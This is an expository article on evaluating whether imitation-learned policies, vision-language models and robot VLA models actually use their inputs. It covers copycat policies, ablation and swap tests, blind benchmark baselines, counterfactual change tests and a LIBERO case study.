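The most common case is a policy that repeats its last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem. If a recording shows a driver braking for 50 time steps at a red light and then accelerating for 50, repeating the previous action is correct at every step except the one where the light changes. A policy that did this on the road would never start moving again. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when an expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the previous action from its inputs. Two consecutive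 camera frames may be enough to infer it.

Researchers trained a small network to predict each of a simulated robot's actions from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitating policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On one task, HalfCheetah, some imitators never started moving. The researchers then trained policies to discard information about the previous action unless it also helped predict the next one. On Walker2d, this raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428. Removing the history entirely gave 363, because a single frame didn't show how fast the joints were moving.

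Copying remains a problem in 2026. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly through forests by imitating an expert on about 5.5 million frames. The drone's velocity commands had a median error of 0.02 metres per second on held-out recordings, yet it completed none of its 60 missions. Lee then replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame. The table shows the median change in the drone's command, in metres per second.

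| Training | Last command swapped | Measured velocity swapped | Image swapped | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, all inputs | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Imitation, last command withheld | n/a | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Expert corrections, all inputs | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 21.1% |
| Expert corrections, both withheld | n/a | n/a | 0.43 | 13.3% |

When Lee withheld the last command, the drone copied its measured velocity instead, which carries much the same information. For the last two rows, Lee used DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. Withholding both the command and the velocity finally made the image matter, but the drone predicted the expert less accurately and completed fewer missions than with all inputs. Lee trained each version only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

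Blurring the recorded images would probably have been as misleading as simulating bad weather was for the driving planner VAD, since even replacing the whole image barely changed the first drone's commands. The choice of flights also affects the result. The third drone's commands changed by 0.17 when Lee swapped images from flights that the drone had partly flown itself, and by at least 1.41 in a tenth of those frames. Its commands depended on the camera in some situations that the expert's recordings rarely contained.

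Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning". They train a small module to correct a large robot model, using moments when a person takes over. The module learns to predict the difference between the person's action and the model's. They prove that if the module receives the model's action as an input, this task is equivalent to learning the person's whole action from scratch, with the model's contribution cancelled out. Withholding that input worked here. On a real socket-insertion task, two hours of human data raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. Withholding probably worked better than it did for Lee's drone because the small module could not easily infer the model's action from its other inputs.

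*BPP* (2026) uses a vision-language model to select a few important frames from a robot's history, instead of giving the policy every recent frame. The policy therefore has less information from which to reconstruct the last action.

### Penalties on change and noisy training

Designers often want a policy's output to be stable, and may add a penalty for changes in it. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is constant. Suppose the depot trains its robot on two photographs of each parcel, one clean and one blurred, to maximise

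objective = accuracy on clean photographs − λ × share of parcels with two different chutes

The weight λ sets the cost of instability. With mild blur, the label reader chooses different chutes for 18.5% of parcels if its errors are independent (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85). It therefore scores 0.95 − 0.185λ, while "always left" scores 0.80 for any λ. "Always left" wins when λ exceeds 0.15 / 0.185, or about 0.81. More generally, the threshold is

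λ* = value of observation / instability of the policy that uses the input

| Parcels and blur in training | Value of the label | Reader's instability | λ above which "always left" wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% belong left, mild blur | 15 points | 18.5% | 0.81 |
| 80% belong left, heavy blur | 15 points | 32% | 0.47 |
| 50% belong left, mild blur | 45 points | 18.5% | 2.43 |
| 50% belong left, heavy blur | 45 points | 32% | 1.41 |

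A weight of 1 would be safe for the half-and-half stream but would make "always left" the best policy for the original one. A designer who copied the weight from another project could easily miss this. Reading only some of the labels is never better than both reading all of them and reading none, so the best policy switches directly from reading every label to reading none, with no gradual warning.

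Smoothness penalties, which reduce the score whenever consecutive actions differ, are harsher because they apply even when the change is correct. In the original stream, even a robot that read every label perfectly would switch chutes between consecutive parcels 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). "Always left" would score higher than that robot once λ exceeded 0.625 (0.20 / 0.32), and a better camera wouldn't help. A hard limit on how often the robot may switch creates the same incentive without a λ.

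Heavy noise in training can make a policy ignore an input even without any penalty. In the original stream, the label stops being useful once the robot misreads more than 20% of labels. If it misreads 5% of clean labels and 30% of heavily blurred ones, its overall error rate reaches 20% when 60% of the training photographs are blurred. If more than 60% are blurred, the robot should always go left, even when the photograph is clean, unless it can tell clean photographs from blurred ones and read the label only in the clean ones. Designers should therefore check whether the policy can detect the noise.

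Pressure to ignore inputs can also help. Wen and colleagues penalised their policies for each bit of information that passed from the part that processes observations to the part that chooses actions. This alone raised the Walker2d reward from 592 to 962, apparently by removing some of the information that encouraged copying. But only a policy that passes on no information about its observations avoids the penalty entirely, so weighting the penalty heavily enough would again favour a constant policy.

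The depot figures show which policy is best under each objective, but they don't measure how often real training finds it. The evidence that stability penalties cause policies to ignore inputs is weaker than the evidence for redundancy or copying, which researchers have observed in trained robots and simulated vehicles. A weak reward signal may also be a cause in language models, where it can lead to templated reasoning.

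### What to check before testing

Most of these checks need only the training data and the objective. The check for habits also needs recordings of the finished policy.

| Check | Warning sign | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to predict the correct action with and without each input | Removing the input makes little difference | That input and any that could replace it |
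| Count the training cases where two related inputs point to different actions | There are few or none | Both inputs, in cases where they disagree |
| Score the rule "repeat the last action" on the demonstrations | It does about as well as the trained policy | Inputs that show when the action should change |
| Predict the finished policy's actions from time or location alone | The predictions are nearly perfect | Information from early in the episode, after moving the policy off its usual path |
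| Compare the penalty weight with λ* | The weight is close to λ* or above it | Inputs that add little to the score |
| Estimate the error rate of each input under the training noise | The input no longer improves the best decision | That input under clean conditions |

The "repeat the last action" check is especially easy to run, and it would have revealed the problem with Lee's drone. The expert's previous command was within about 0.02 metres per second of its next one, so copying it would have matched the trained policy's error.

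These checks identify inputs that a policy could ignore, but some of the inputs they flag will be false alarms. If two inputs never disagree in the training data, it may be better to add cases where they do and retrain before testing further. Including such cases in 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, but the maze agent needed much more variety, so the retrained policy still has to be tested on cases where the inputs disagree.

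## Testing dependence by removing inputs and by changing the right answer

The warning signs in a policy's training data suggest which inputs it could be ignoring. To find out whether it ignores one, a tester has to remove or alter that input while the trained policy runs. Input ablation removes the information and measures how far performance falls. A change test alters the input so that a different action becomes correct.

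### Four ways to remove an input

The table shows how each kind of ablation would affect the parcel robot on the original stream, with a clean camera.

| Method | What the tester does | Label reader | "Always left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the labels alone | 95% | 80% |
| Blank | Covers every label with a black square | 80% or 20%, depending on its default chute | 80% |
| Constant value | Shows the same label every time | 77% with a left label, 23% with a right label | 80% |
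| Noise | Replaces every label with random pixels | 50%, if it reads half of them as "left" | 80% |
| Swap | Gives each parcel another parcel's label at random | 66% | 80% |

Suppose two robots read labels equally well and differ only in where they send a parcel with no label. Blanking the labels could lower one robot's score by 15 points and the other's by 75. Swapping labels between parcels avoids this problem because every parcel still has a real label, and 80% of the labels still say "left". The only change is that a label no longer indicates where its parcel belongs. Either robot now reads "left" on 77% of labels, wherever the parcel belongs, so it scores 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.23, or about 66%. That is lower than the blind baseline of 80% because the robot still follows the labels.

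A blank can also be a strange input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reproduces an example from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) in which researchers blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph and a classifier called it a crossword puzzle. The black squares had become the most striking thing in the picture. The 2022 paper calls this effect missingness bias. It can mislead a doctor as well as a tester. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows that masking unimportant regions of a scan can push a classifier towards "healthy" while the tumour is still visible.

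Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of ablation on the same systems in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked yes-or-no questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a given finding, then replaced every X-ray with noise or a photograph of a cat. Three general or medical models that normally used the image said "No" whenever they gave an answer. They kept 25% to 41% of their correct answers, the ones where "No" was right. One of the three, Qwen3-VL-32B, kept 64% when it received no image. Another, Gemma-4-26B, often declined to answer, usually with the reply "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

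When a test swaps inputs, the replacements should come from the same source as the originals, or the policy may recognise them as replacements. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined a benchmark that pairs questions with unsuitable images from other collections. A classifier that saw only the images ranked a mismatched image above a normal one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a benchmark with masked images, the figure was 100%.

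Swapping one of several related inputs can also create combinations that never occur. If right-bound parcels were always heavy, a random swap would put right labels on light parcels. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that such combinations force a model to make predictions on inputs unlike its training data, which can make an irrelevant input look important. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) restricts the shuffling to plausible combinations. At the depot, the tester could swap labels only between parcels of similar weight. But if weight reveals the chute, most parcels would get a label for the same chute as before and nothing would change, so the tester has to swap label and weight together.

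The same applies to any inputs that duplicate each other, including parts of a single image. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as evidence for a finding. This changed only 30% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers. But in 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologist had marked more than one region, and the mask covered only one of them. In the remaining cases, masking changed 38% of the model's correct answers. Two radiologists who answered from similarly masked X-rays changed 38% and 13% of their correct answers, so even someone who certainly uses the image can often still answer correctly when a region is missing.

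### Scores without the premise or the picture

Blind scores became a well-known check on language benchmarks in 2018, through research on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the answer should depend on both sentences. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple classifier trained on the hypotheses alone still did well.

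The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the right answer. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote a contradiction by adding the word "not" and a neutral hypothesis by inventing a motive for the sale. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) later measured 69.4% accuracy from hypotheses alone and 88.3% from premise and hypothesis together, on a benchmark with three possible answers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in hypotheses written by language models.

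A high score for a separate blind model shows that the data contain a clue, but not that other models use it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes. A low score doesn't show that the data are free of clues, either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) hid half of a code in each premise and the other half in its hypothesis. Neither half revealed the answer, so both partial baselines scored no better than chance on the clue. A model that saw both halves could score perfectly without doing any inference.

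Researchers now run the same check on models that answer questions about pictures, usually by withholding the picture from the model itself. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, used questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested newer models on wider benchmarks. The last three rows give their counts of correct answers as percentages.

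| Questions | Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 NEJM questions that clinicians said need the image | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| MMMU-Pro, academic subjects | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, medicine | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |
| MicroVQA, microscopy | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% |

Asadi and colleagues report that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, across four models and six benchmarks. Their counts for three of those benchmarks give lower shares, from 47% to 75%. Either way, the blind scores are well above the 20% or 25% expected from guessing.

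Images help much more on some tests than on others. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that they added 77 points on questions about scanned documents but only one point on MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini 3 Pro gained 40 points from the images on the same benchmark, so the one-point gain is probably due as much to the study's weaker models and tight limit on answer length as to the questions. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), which uses CT and MRI scans, accuracy without the images fell close to chance. Most of the remaining accuracy came from medical models that nearly always chose "no pathology seen".

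A score can also stay the same when removing the image makes a policy switch to a constant answer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that accuracy fell by up to 60 points on some tasks but barely changed on others, often because the models had switched to one common answer. *JMed48k* (2026) therefore sorts questions by whether the model is right with the image, without it, both or neither. If an image corrected 15 answers in 100 and made 15 others wrong, the total score would stay the same although 30 answers had changed.

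The wording of the prompt can also affect the blind score. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 NEJM questions without images, far below chance, because it usually refused to answer. Gu and colleagues note that refusing may be more sensible. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. A tester who wants the highest blind score should therefore try prompts with and without that instruction.

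Training finds more clues than prompting does. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On a held-out test, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than ten points on average. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends that designers train a blind model on the test's own text. On one spatial reasoning benchmark, this training raised the blind model's score by 17.9 points.

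Deleting every question that a model answers correctly without the image is a crude fix, because it also deletes questions the model guessed by luck. Asadi and colleagues deleted the questions that any of three models answered correctly without the image, which removed 74% to 77% of each benchmark. Lucky guesses could account for much of that share. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), even if every question needed its image.

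### Swapping in the opposite answer

In their main test, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with another patient's and kept the question the same. The new X-ray had the same correct answer as the old one in a same-label swap, and the opposite answer in an opposite-label swap. They then counted how many of a system's originally correct answers changed.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Changed by same-label swap | Changed by opposite-label swap |
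|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text, which gets no image | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B received every image and answered "Yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. Someone who checked only whether its answers changed with the image would have concluded that it was using the X-rays. The first three systems did use them, though they kept about half of their correct answers after a swap made those answers wrong.

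The useful number is the gap between the last two columns. It is zero for a policy that ignores the image, whether the policy always says "Yes" or picks "Yes" at random 80% of the time. Unlike accuracy with the image removed, the gap doesn't depend on how common each answer is. It doesn't show which part of the X-ray the system used, because two patients differ in more than one finding.

When accuracy is the only measure, a constant policy can even outscore experts. On 80 X-rays that all showed the finding in question, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% and three radiologists scored 59% to 81%. On 200 X-rays whose correct answers were split evenly between "Yes" and "No", two of those radiologists scored 82% and 86%, and no AI system scored above 73%.

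### Edited pictures and altered problems

Any pair of inputs with different correct answers sets a limit on a policy that can't tell them apart. It gives the same answer, or the same mixture of answers, to both. Its chances of being right on the two therefore add up to at most 100%:

share right on both ≥ score on originals + score on altered versions − 100%

The right-hand side is a lower bound, so a positive result proves that the change affected some of the answers, but a negative result is inconclusive.

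Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The drop is a sign of brittle visual reasoning, as they conclude, but GPT-5 was still using the images, though not reliably. The two scores add up to 135%, so it must have correctly answered both versions of at least 35% of the questions. Gu and colleagues caution that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

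Counting tasks show more directly how much models rely on prior knowledge. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) edited pictures of animals to add an extra leg, and the models it tested counted the legs correctly 2% of the time. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 models averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on edited ones, and most of their errors gave the usual count. People did nearly as well on the edited pictures as on the ordinary ones.

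*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* established this approach for text. Experts, mostly the benchmarks' own designers, edited items from ten language benchmarks without consulting a model, so that the test wouldn't be tailored to one model's mistakes. Most edits took one to three minutes. On film reviews, a leading model of the time scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions, while people scored about 94% on both. On statements about pairs of photographs, another model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and it got every version right for only 30.1% of the items.

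Altering maths problems applies the same idea to models that may have memorised a solution. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected 158 simple text problems and changed a phrase in each. In one original problem, two cars leave cities 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions and never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the originals and 29.9% on the altered problems.

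The models might have treated the altered phrase as a typo. Yan and colleagues checked this by telling them that the problem was correct and to read it literally. That raised o1's score to 41.0%, so mistaking the change for a typo explains some of the failures but not most of them. The same instruction cut Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, partly because models began to quibble over ordinary words such as "fair".

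*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added a control by editing 279 competition problems in two ways, both of which changed the answer. Simple edits left the original solution method intact, while hard edits made it fail. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard ones. The model can't have been ignoring the numbers, or it would have failed the simple edits too. Part of the drop after hard edits came from the harder mathematics. In a sample of 20 errors, Huang and colleagues attributed 40% to the model's reuse of a memorised method or assumption.

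| Change test | Model | Originals | Altered | Right on both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | 35% |
| Counting in pictures | Average of 16 | 91.6% | 49.5% | 41% |
| Simple problems, one phrase altered | o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 16% |
| Simple problems, one phrase altered | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 9% |
| Competition maths, hard edits | o1-mini | 94.3% | 78.5% | 73% |

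The failure persists in newer models than those in these maths studies. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) altered the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which the contestant should switch doors, so that the contestant should stay. Several models still recommended switching. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 responded to how a problem looked rather than what it required. It ran them without extended reasoning, so its results may understate what they can do.

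Good change tests are hard to produce automatically. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) used a language model to generate 450 altered versions of 90 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Only 34 passed checks that the new problem was consistent, had a solution, and needed a different solution from the original.

### Robust classifiers that miss a real change

A policy can pass its invariance tests because the tester wrongly assumed that the changes don't matter. Tramèr and colleagues' study of handwritten digits, the source of the certified classifier described earlier, shows how to check that assumption. For each of 100 images, they had a program find the closest example of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and alter the image to look more like it without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and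 unaltered digits.

When edits could change brightness by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, people saw a different digit in 21 of the 100 images. An ordinary neural network's labels matched these new human labels 33% of the time, while those of a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never did. The sample is small, but the larger the changes a network was trained to resist, the less often its labels matched people's. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, with a limit of 0.4, and people saw a new digit in 88% of them.

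These networks still do well on the standard test because its digits are unusually tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in this collection, and changes of 0.4 don't disturb it, but it is a weak predictor of 8s in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

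Before counting an unchanged output as a success, a tester should ask people to label a sample of the altered inputs. If their labels differ from the original label, the alteration belongs in a change test.

### Reading the tests together

The table below assumes that a policy has passed an invariance test and that the tester wants to know why.

| When the input is removed | Change test | Verdict | Depot example |
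|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Fails | The policy ignores the input | "Always left" |
| Performance falls | Passes | Evidence of real robustness | A robot that reads labels through mild blur |
| Performance falls | Fails | The policy reacts to the input's presence but not its content | A robot that stops if it sees no label and otherwise goes left |
| No effect | Passes | The information arrives by another route | A robot that reads the barcode when the address is missing |

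The robot that stops when it sees no label would score 0% with blank labels and its usual 80% with swapped labels. If performance falls under blanking and the policy also fails the change test, the tester should therefore repeat the ablation with a swap. If performance still falls, the policy is using something in the input other than the part the change test altered, perhaps the colour of the box.

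The change test for the barcode robot has to alter the barcode and the address together, or they will contradict each other. Removing both should lower performance. Likewise, a robot model that succeeds without its written instruction may be inferring the task from the objects in front of it.

Real policies often fit between two rows, as the X-ray systems did, so the scores are worth reporting along with the verdict. A failed change test means little if the policy can't handle the original inputs. A pass applies only to the kinds of change the tester tried. For example, the label reader could follow every change from left to right and still fail on a label for a third chute.

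### How many trials a verdict needs

"No effect" is the hardest result in the table to establish. If a policy succeeds at rates p₁ and p₂ in two conditions, with n independent episodes in each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

At 90% success and 50 episodes per condition, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two success rates is 1.96 × √(0.0018 + 0.0018), or about 12 points. Suppose a robot succeeds in 45 of 50 episodes with its camera and 42 of 50 without it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are consistent with anything from a 7-point gain to a 19-point loss without the camera. If removing the camera lowered success from 90% to 80%, a test of this size would detect the drop only about 29% of the time.

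| Episodes per condition | Margin on the difference, at 90% success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 points |
| 50 | 12 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 277 | 5 points |
| 1,729 | 2 points |

Robotics experiments are usually at the top of this table. *PhAIL* (2026) gives 10 to 20 runs as typical, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites 50 per condition as one team's standard for physical robots. Starting both conditions from the same positions and comparing them pair by pair removes some of the variation. The second survey estimates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference, but a 5-point difference still takes 600 to 1,500 pairs, according to *PhAIL*. Testers can also use a method from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) to check the results as they arrive and stop early. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that sequential testing can save up to 32%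 of the trials.

To claim that an input makes no difference, a tester should first decide how large a difference would matter, then show that the plausible range for the difference lies inside that limit. The usual equivalence test uses a 90% confidence interval. With 50 episodes per condition and a 90% success rate, that interval extends almost 10 points either way, so even a perfect tie would barely support a claim of "less than 10 points". The limit also has to be strict enough. Lotfinia and colleagues set theirs at 10 points, and the interval for Qwen3-VL-32B's advantage over the text-only model was 5.6 to 9.6, so the two counted as equivalent even though Qwen3-VL-32B was clearly better.

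Change tests need far fewer trials to rule out a policy that ignores its input. Such a policy gets both halves of a pair right at most 25% of the time, even if it acts at random, because its chances of giving each of the two right answers add up to at most 100%, and so their product is at most 25%. If a robot gets both halves right in 15 of 20 independent pairs, the probability that a policy ignoring the input would do at least that well is at most about 4 in a million. For 9 of 20, it is at most about 4%.

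## A worked case: robot models that appear robust to reworded instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. To check whether the model can handle different phrasings, testers reword the instruction and measure how far the success rate falls. A small drop is evidence of robustness only if the model was using the instruction.

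Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. Researchers mainly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks. In Object, the robot puts a named item in a basket. In Spatial, the instruction identifies the item by its location, such as the black bowl next to the cookie box. Long (also called LIBERO-10) has longer tasks, such as turning on a stove and then putting a pot on it. The tasks in Goal all take place in the same scene.

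The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, and the items' starting positions barely differ. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) measured the 50 standard starting states of each Object task. In six of the ten tasks, the target item always starts in the same place, and in the other four its starting position varies by at most 1.9 centimetres. A model can therefore learn to recognise a task from the arrangement of the items, which makes the instruction redundant. In Goal, the arrangement doesn't identify the task, so a robot that received no instruction and finished one task per episode would pick the requested one about 10% of the time.

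### A surprisingly small drop

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of disturbance. It used a language model to rewrite the instructions by adding irrelevant remarks, replacing names with descriptions or making the required reasoning more complex. In one rewrite, a plate became "the flat surface used for holding food". The table gives the average drop across the ten models and the scores of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of the open model OpenVLA.

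| Disturbance | Average drop | OpenVLA-OFT's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 97.1% |
| Background textures | 23.1 points | 92.4% |
| Reworded instruction | 25.3 points | 81.5% |
| Lighting | 29.6 points | 85.8% |
| Object layout | 29.7 points | 77.1% |
| Sensor noise | 39.8 points | 76.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60.1 points | 37.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 62.1 points | 59.7% |

Rewording the instructions caused the second smallest average drop in success rate, which Fei and colleagues found suspicious. In their table, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5%, more than a sixfold increase in failures, although they describe it as "barely affected" by rewording. The original OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 26.8%. Rewording would not have lowered the success rate of a policy that ignored its instructions entirely.

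This is partly because the average combines tasks where the wording hardly matters with tasks where it matters a great deal. On the final version of the benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 99.0% of the reworded tasks in the Object suite but only 53.2% of those in the Goal suite. Goal was also the worst suite under rewording for seven of the ten models.

### Blank instructions, replaced goals and black cameras

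Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for the small drop. The models might understand language well enough to cope with new wording, they might pick out a few keywords, or they might make little use of the instruction. The researchers thought the keyword explanation was unlikely, because some of the rewrites replaced the keywords and still had little effect.

OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well on Object when given a blank instruction, so neither good language understanding nor keyword matching can explain its success there.

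They also ran a change test in Object scenes, changing the instruction to name a different item on the table, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changing the success condition to match. Success fell almost to zero. Recordings show that in nearly all of the attempts, the robot carried out the old task. When told to fetch the butter, for example, it put the alphabet soup in the basket. This suggests that the robot failed because it didn't follow the new instruction. The success rate alone could also mean that it understood the instruction but couldn't grasp the new item.

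The third test replaced camera images with black ones. Success fell to nearly zero when every image was black. Three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time when only the external camera was blacked out. The camera test is a useful comparison for the blank-instruction test because it shows that removing an input ruins performance when the models need it.

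Together, these tests are strong evidence that OpenVLA-OFT ignores its instructions on Object. The Goal results don't support the broader claim in the paper's abstract that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely".

Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions significantly reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance only on Long, which is also hard to explain. Blank instructions should have been disastrous on Goal too, because the scene doesn't reveal which of the ten tasks to do. Other models fail more than 90% of the time on Goal when the instruction is empty. Either OpenVLA-OFT had some other clue to the task or its reported Goal result is wrong.

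### When the new instruction never reaches the robot

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, reached a similar conclusion from a task in which the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the empty space where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx" or random letters. These examples all come from a single Object task, the type of task where the instruction is least necessary.

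LIBERO-PRO also scores models on reworded instructions and on changed tasks. On its public leaderboard, OpenVLA averages 97% with reworded instructions and 0% on changed tasks. π0.5, a newer model from Physical Intelligence, averages 96% and 1%. Judging by these scores, both models appear to ignore their instructions.

In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) found a fault in the usual way of running the LIBERO-PRO benchmark. LIBERO-PRO writes the new instruction inside each task file, but the standard loading code takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. The robot therefore receives the original instruction both when the wording changes and when the task changes. A robot that followed instructions perfectly would do well on the reworded tasks but fail the changed ones, because it would still attempt the original task. Its scores would look just like those of a robot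 that ignores language.

Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which leaderboard entries this affects. They cite an independent re-evaluation of π0.5 posted in an online issue thread. In it, the model's score on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% once it received the new instruction. They did not repeat that test. Even 26% is low, but some of the failures may come from tasks that require movements the model never learned.

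The fault could also explain why OpenVLA scores 97% on reworded instructions in LIBERO-PRO but 26.8% in LIBERO-Plus. Another possible reason is that the LIBERO-Plus rewrites are harder to understand.

### Failing because of two extra words

Ide and colleagues found a different problem in LIBERO-Plus. Of its 10,030 instructions, 8,493 (84.7%) contained stray settings. For example, an instruction to put the soup in the basket might end with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381".

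The 1,537 reworded instructions contain no stray text, so the problem doesn't directly affect the drop from rewording. But it affects the other six kinds of disturbance. If the original experiments used the same text, it may have made those drops larger and so made rewording look mild by comparison. For OpenVLA-OFT the effect is probably small, since removing the stray text raised its score by at most 4.4 points on any suite.

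The effect was large for two other models: SmolVLA, a small open model, and SmolVLA-LP, a version with extra training on LIBERO-Plus data. Removing the stray text raised SmolVLA-LP's success on the Object variants from 7.3% to 59.0%. It also reversed the ranking of SmolVLA-LP and π0, an older Physical Intelligence model. π0 led by 36.5 points with the stray text and trailed by 12.4 points without it.

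The content of the stray text hardly mattered. On a sample of 100 Object variants, SmolVLA-LP scored 62.3% without the stray text, 10.0% with it, and 11.3% when Ide and colleagues replaced it with the same number of neutral words. Adding two neutral words, such as "instead presumably", to the standard Object instructions lowered SmolVLA-LP's score from 87.4% to 11.4% and SmolVLA's from 69.0% to 37.2%. Random pairs of ordinary words lowered the scores by similar amounts.

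These two models might not understand their instructions. To check this on Goal, Ide and colleagues gave the robot the instruction for a different task in the same scene and recorded whether it completed that task or the episode's original one.

| Model, Goal tasks | Own instruction | Two neutral words added | Another task's instruction: named task completed | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
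| π0 | 81.2% | 78.6% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 4.8% |
| SmolVLA | 77.6% | 16.0% | 82.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 87.2% | 36.0% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | 96.8% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 4.6% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.6% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 5.8% |
| EVO-1 | 89.0% | 84.4% | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 9.2% |

All eight models switched to the new task, and none ever completed the original one. The two SmolVLA models pass this change test about as well as π0.5 does. Their fault is that they stop taking the correct action even when it hasn't changed. OpenVLA-OFT has the opposite fault on Object, where it keeps doing the same thing when the correct action changes.

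SmolVLA follows its instructions as long as nobody adds an extra word. A test that only reworded instructions would rank it below a robot that ignores its instructions entirely. The two faults also explain how Lian and colleagues could find robot models that seem to ignore language while Watts and Cui found others that depend heavily on a single word.

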